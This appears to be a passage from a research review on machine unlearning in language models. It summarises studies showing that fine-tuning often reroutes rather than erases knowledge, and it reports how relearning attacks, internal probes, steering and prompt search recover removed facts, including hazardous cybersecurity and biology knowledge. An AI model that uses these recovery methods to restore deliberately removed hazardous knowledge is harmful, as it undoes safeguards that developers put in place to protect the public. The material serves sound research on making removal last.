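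The results also depend on the kind of question. In one IdkNLL model, yes/no questions averaged 0.624, while names, titles and other answers stayed below 0.05. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" works as a kind of denial for a yes/no question but has no connection with a person's name. This explanation is tentative because there were only 21 yes/no questions.

A low UDS means the full model can still recover the answer from the unlearned model's states, so the knowledge is still there. But a high score doesn't show that the weights have lost it. In the toy model, cutting the coefficient for "Hermione" from 2 to 0.2 removes nearly all trace of the name from the state, even though the value vector is intact. If this happened in an early layer, the later states would look much like a retain model's, and UDS would be high even though the knowledge had only been rerouted. General damage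 to the model can also raise the score, because UDS is capped at 1, however far a state is from the retain model's.

All 150 models were versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and the forget set was TOFU's invented authors, whom the models had learned about in a short fine-tuning run. Facts that appeared thousands of times in a model's original training may be harder to remove. Lee, Kim and Jo ran a basic check on larger models, using retain models trained without 10%, 50% or all of the forget set. At 8 billion weights, these scored 0.101, 0.455 and 1.000, in the right order, but they did not test unlearned models at that size. When there is no retain model, they propose using D₂ alone. This ranked the 150 models almost identically, though it doesn't measure how close any of them is to true forgetting.

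### Where the states begin to differ

Evidence from larger models suggests that unlearning changes late layers most. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated the TOFU dataset into four more languages and used DPO to remove 1% of its fictional authors from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. They compared the models' internal states at the last token of each question before and after unlearning. In Qwen, the cosine similarity between the two states stayed high through the early and middle layers and fell mainly in the later ones. This fits the restoration experiment, where most of the effect reached the output through the last layers' coefficients.

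However, cosine similarity is a crude measure of states. It was high even between unrelated questions, and Xiang and colleagues caution that it doesn't show whether a model is retrieving a fact. When they plotted the states along their two main directions of variation, the states before and after unlearning had separated by layer 10 for Chinese questions. For English questions, they often stayed in the same broad cluster, but the two states for any one question were still far apart. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2026) likewise reports detectable traces of unlearning in intermediate activations, though its classifiers could detect unlearning from a model's outputs alone. The middle layers may therefore change in ways that matter even while their states keep pointing in almost the same direction.

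## Whether unlearned knowledge comes back, and what makes removal last

If unlearning mostly reroutes knowledge, the weights that produce the answer are still in the model, and brief further training should bring the knowledge back. The training only has to restore the coefficients that control how strongly those weights are used. An unlearned model should therefore recover the facts faster than a retain model could learn them. If unlearning had erased the facts, both models would need about the same amount of training.

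A small change to the weights might also bring the knowledge back. Developers often quantize a model, rounding its weights to fewer digits to save memory. If the permitted values are 0.02 apart, a weight that unlearning moved from 0.100 to 0.104 rounds back to 0.10, which undoes that part of the unlearning. Fine-tuning moved the concept vectors by less than 1% of their length, so the risk is plausible. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, mention quantization as a possible way to revive knowledge, but they tested only further training.

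### Relearning tests

A relearning test trains an unlearned model briefly and checks whether the knowledge returns. Several recent studies use a design that Deeb and Roger introduced in 2024:

1. Split the forget set into two parts, T and V, so that the facts in T reveal as little as possible about those in V.
2. Unlearn both parts.
3. Train the model on T alone, then test it on V.

The retraining never shows the model the answers in V, so if those answers return, the model probably still had them. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports this test for five existing methods and its own method, KUnBR. The table gives LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on V after unlearning and then after retraining on T. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%.

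| Method | Invented birth years | Hazardous knowledge | Dates of historical events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.3 | 65.6 | 63.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 23.5 → 87.2 | 29.2 → 66.8 | 25.9 → 50.6 |
| Gradient Difference | 64.9 → 80.2 | 30.5 → 62.4 | 25.9 → 68.3 |
| RMU | 36.3 → 88.5 | 29.9 → 64.9 | 24.2 → 68.3 |
| Training on wrong answers | 61.7 → 73.8 | 26.2 → 52.2 | 18.3 → 65.8 |
| NPO | 71.3 → 78.3 | 35.6 → 58.4 | 26.5 → 67.7 |
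| KUnBR | 36.9 → 43.9 | 29.2 → 38.8 | 25.9 → 36.0 |

The birth years give the clearest evidence. They belong to randomly generated people, so learning one person's birth year doesn't help a model predict another's, and a retain model's accuracy should stay near 25% however long it trains on T. But training on T reversed more than 80% of the apparent forgetting for both gradient ascent and RMU. Accuracy after NPO rose by only seven points, but NPO had caused little forgetting.

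The other columns are harder to interpret. After retraining, four of the methods scored higher on historical dates than the original model had. Training on T must therefore also teach something else, such as how to handle this kind of question, and some of the recovery may come from that. Retraining a retain model in the same way would show how much.

The choice of retraining data also affects what a test can prove. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) compares retraining on the forget set, on the retain set and on unrelated text. A model retrained on the forget set could be learning the facts again, but recovery after training on unrelated text would be hard to explain unless the facts had survived unlearning.

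Some knowledge returns without any retraining. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025), larger GPT-2 models appeared better at unlearning question-and-answer pairs about people, but tests on biographies showed they had kept the same information.

### Why retraining undoes unlearning so easily

To look for an explanation, Xiao and colleagues recorded the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor components accounted for the rest.

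Unlearning mainly changed the activations along the dominant components and left the minor ones almost as they were. Retraining then reversed the dominant changes, often by more than 90%, but reversed much less of the change along minor components. Xiao and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the share that retraining recovers:

recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² n)

Here σ² is the variance along a component, n is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If c σ² n is 3 for a dominant component, retraining recovers about 95% of the change along it, but only about 3% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. Intuitively, many texts share the dominant directions, so training on T also moves the model's activations for V. Minor components carry more of what is specific to each text.

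Their fix, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, which pushes training to act on the minor ones. They combined it with an earlier method, CIR, which removes dominant directions from the weight updates. As before, the table shows accuracy on V before and after retraining on T, here with both methods added to MLP Breaking, which turns MLP outputs away from their original directions.

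| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of historical events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| With MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| With CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| With both | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

Most of the improvement came from CIR. MCU added to it but did little by itself. A control experiment still supports the explanation. On the cybersecurity questions, accuracy after retraining was 31.6% with MCU, compared with about 37% when the same number of middle-ranked or random directions were removed instead. General knowledge declined very little.

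These results show that fine-tuning can remove knowledge in a way that withstands a fixed amount of retraining, which is weaker than erasing it. By the formula, a component with a hundredth of the variance recovers just as fully if the retraining lasts a hundred times longer. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that an attacker could not reliably rebuild the minor components even with longer retraining, but their theory treats training as approximately linear.

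### Answers that survive inside the model

Knowledge may also be readable from a model's internal states when its outputs no longer seem to reveal it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a small decoder, or probe, at each layer to turn that layer's state into an answer. Each probe was trained on 80% of the forget questions and tested on the rest.

In one example from a set of news articles, the correct answer was 2005. A LLaMA2-7B model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 still produced 2005. The last few layers had apparently turned a correct internal answer into a wrong output, which is consistent with the late-layer coefficient result. Across three benchmarks, the probes recovered more knowledge from most of the unlearned models than the models' own outputs revealed. RMU had looked robust to simpler probes that chose between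 fixed options, but probes that could write freely recovered more.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also proved that a state can hold information that the output does not show. If moving the state in some direction adds the same amount to every word's score, the probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on differences between scores. Anything the model stores along that direction therefore does not show up in the output. The proof shows that this is possible, not that unlearning usually works this way. A successful probe does not always reveal leftover knowledge either, since a probe trained on many related questions may guess some answers. Probing a retain model the same way would provide a baseline.

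They then built the probes into the training objective of a new method, PARS:

minimise L(unlearn) + α L(retain) − β L(probe)

L(unlearn) is the NPO loss, and L(probe) is the average loss of the best probes for the current model. The probes learn to extract the forget set from several layers, while the model learns to make them fail. The constants α and β set the balance between the loss terms.

On the news benchmark, Reisizadeh and colleagues retrained the models on a small part of the forget set. Word-for-word recall scores then reached 26.8 for PARS and 41.3 for SAM, a method designed to resist relearning, while factual recall scores were 45.3 and 50.1. The PARS scores are 35% and 10% lower than the SAM scores, smaller reductions than the 61% and 19% reported in the paper's text. On TOFU, PARS began with a lower score than NPO, but both scored 20.4 after retraining. Some of the recovery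 on the news benchmark was probably new learning, because two other methods ended with better word-for-word recall than the original model.

### Predicting recovery from internal geometry

An internal measurement that took little compute and predicted recovery would save developers from running every attack. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) tested one in *The Geometry of Ignorance*. They compared the model's state for a question such as "Which school does Harry Potter attend?" with its state for the same question about an anonymous person. The differences between the two states should point in similar directions across many questions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. They call this scattering fragmentation.

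Their measures separated Harry Potter from TOFU's invented authors in all ten models they tried. They then unlearned three subjects in three models with five methods and tried to recover the knowledge. The results depended on the form of attack:

- More scattered states went with less recovery from examples in the prompt, with a correlation of −0.51.
- They went with more recovery when a program searched for text to add to the prompt (+0.45), or when the researchers added a steering vector to the model's states (+0.48).

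Each figure comes from a different measure of scatter. Peleg and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that examples in the prompt need one coherent direction, while the other attacks benefit from more directions to exploit. Even the −0.51 should be treated with caution, because examples in the prompt recovered almost nothing on average from any method. A developer therefore couldn't use a high or low fragmentation score alone to certify that knowledge is gone.

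### Does it help to aim at the stored knowledge?

If ordinary fine-tuning leaves knowledge in place, finding and editing the stored knowledge should make its removal last longer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes components that look up a fact from those that later extract it for the output. The researchers expected edits to the lookup components to be more robust, since an attacker might find another way to extract a fact that has already entered the residual stream.

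Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, tried to edit the stored knowledge directly. Their method, PISCES, works on the value vectors:

1. A sparse autoencoder splits each value vector into simpler features.
2. The researchers select features whose most promoted or most suppressed words clearly belong to the target concept.
3. They find the value vectors that contain those features strongly, replace the features with negative amounts, and put the edited vectors back into the model.

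Researchers tested PISCES and other unlearning methods on 11 concepts, retraining each edited model on text about the removed concept that left out the answers to the test questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, PISCES cut accuracy to 7.7% of its original level, and retraining raised it to 65.4%. With four other methods, accuracy returned to between 93% and 103% of the original level. In Gemma-2-2B, retraining raised accuracy from 14.3% to 51.5% of the original level after PISCES, and to 52.1% after MEMIT. However, MEMIT had cut accuracy on related subjects to 38% of the original level, compared with 84% for PISCES.

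Removal with PISCES lasted longer, but more than half of the original accuracy still came back. The sparse autoencoder may miss some features, and attention layers may hold part of the knowledge. The negative amounts make the edited vectors lower the likelihood of the concept's words, so some of the initial effect may be suppression rather than removal.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose in advance where a model would store the knowledge, so they didn't have to find it later. They trained models on invented people's personal details, divided the people into groups, and let training on each group change only a randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then scored whether unlearning methods changed the right weights more than other weights, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored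 0.515. An "oracle" version of Gradient Difference, which could edit only the correct weights, scored 0.915.

After retraining on other people's details, the oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO was just as resistant on numerical details such as phone numbers. SimNPO's removal was therefore sometimes just as lasting, even though SimNPO barely targeted the right weights. Boglioni and colleagues also did not compare the oracle with ordinary Gradient Difference, so the oracle's advantage over the other methods may not come only from targeting the right weights.

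Other evidence counts more directly against localisation. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments and found that effective unlearning does not depend on changing one particular set of weights. They judged unlearning by how well it balanced forgetting the target with keeping other knowledge, so the result is weaker evidence about which changes last. This balance also depends on the model's structure. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) found that the same unlearning methods did less damage to models that kept different kinds of knowledge more separate.

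Important components also aren't necessarily the best ones to train. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained six-layer models from scratch on artificial facts. Activation patching identified the first MLP layer as important when the model read a fact's subject, and that layer was the best one to edit with ROME, a method that changes single facts by editing MLP weights. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models to change several facts, training the last layers often preserved other knowledge better, and the patching results had given little indication that it would.

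In another Behemoth experiment, two attributes of every subject always had the same value. Full fine-tuning made the model give one fixed answer for the first attribute but barely changed its answers for the second, so anyone could still work out the first by asking for the second. The information was still in the model, which may have stored two copies of it or kept one that it no longer used for the first question.

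### What training only the last layers shows

KUnBR also tries to reach stored knowledge. Guo and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning creates "cover layers", which block an answer while earlier layers still hold it. Once the answer is blocked, further training would do little to change the earlier layers. KUnBR therefore moves a block of layers from a partly unlearned model back into the original model and trains only that block with Gradient Difference. With the original layers around it, the block's remaining knowledge can affect the output again, so the training can act on it.

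This reduced LLaMA3's post-retraining accuracy on the invented birth years from 80.2% to 43.9%. In Zephyr-7B, KUnBR did no better than plain Gradient Difference, ending at 47.1% compared with 46.5%. KUnBR chooses blocks by how strongly the forget-set loss responds to their weights, but by default it retrains six of the model's eight blocks, so its localisation is not very precise.

Guo and colleagues also found that updating only the last two layers worked poorly for unlearning, even though the loss was most sensitive to them. Training the last layers alone may not reproduce changes that began further back, because the coefficients of the last layers depend on all the earlier layers. This could reconcile the finding with the 2024 experiment, where restoring the coefficients of the last two or three layers recovered most of the original output.

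The finding counts against the idea that fine-tuning installs a switch in the last two layers. It doesn't show that the earlier layers store the facts, because two layers may have too few weights to adjust or may need different training settings.

### Whom rerouting protects

Rerouting can protect against ordinary users who see only a model's outputs. If a company runs the model on its own servers, these users can't restore its coefficients, read its internal states or retrain it. That may be enough for a novelist's publisher, but the protection weakens if users can ask for many answers to the same question. On the news benchmark, Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how much of the forgotten content appeared across 64 randomly sampled answers to each question. The original model scored 96.4 and the NPO model 90.9, although some of the matches may have been lucky guesses.

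Rerouting offers little protection against anyone who holds the weights. They can retrain the model or train probes on its internal states, and they don't need the original model to do either. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model on its own servers faces some of the same risk. Fine-tuning can also restore the knowledge unintentionally. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on harmless, unrelated tasks undid unlearning.
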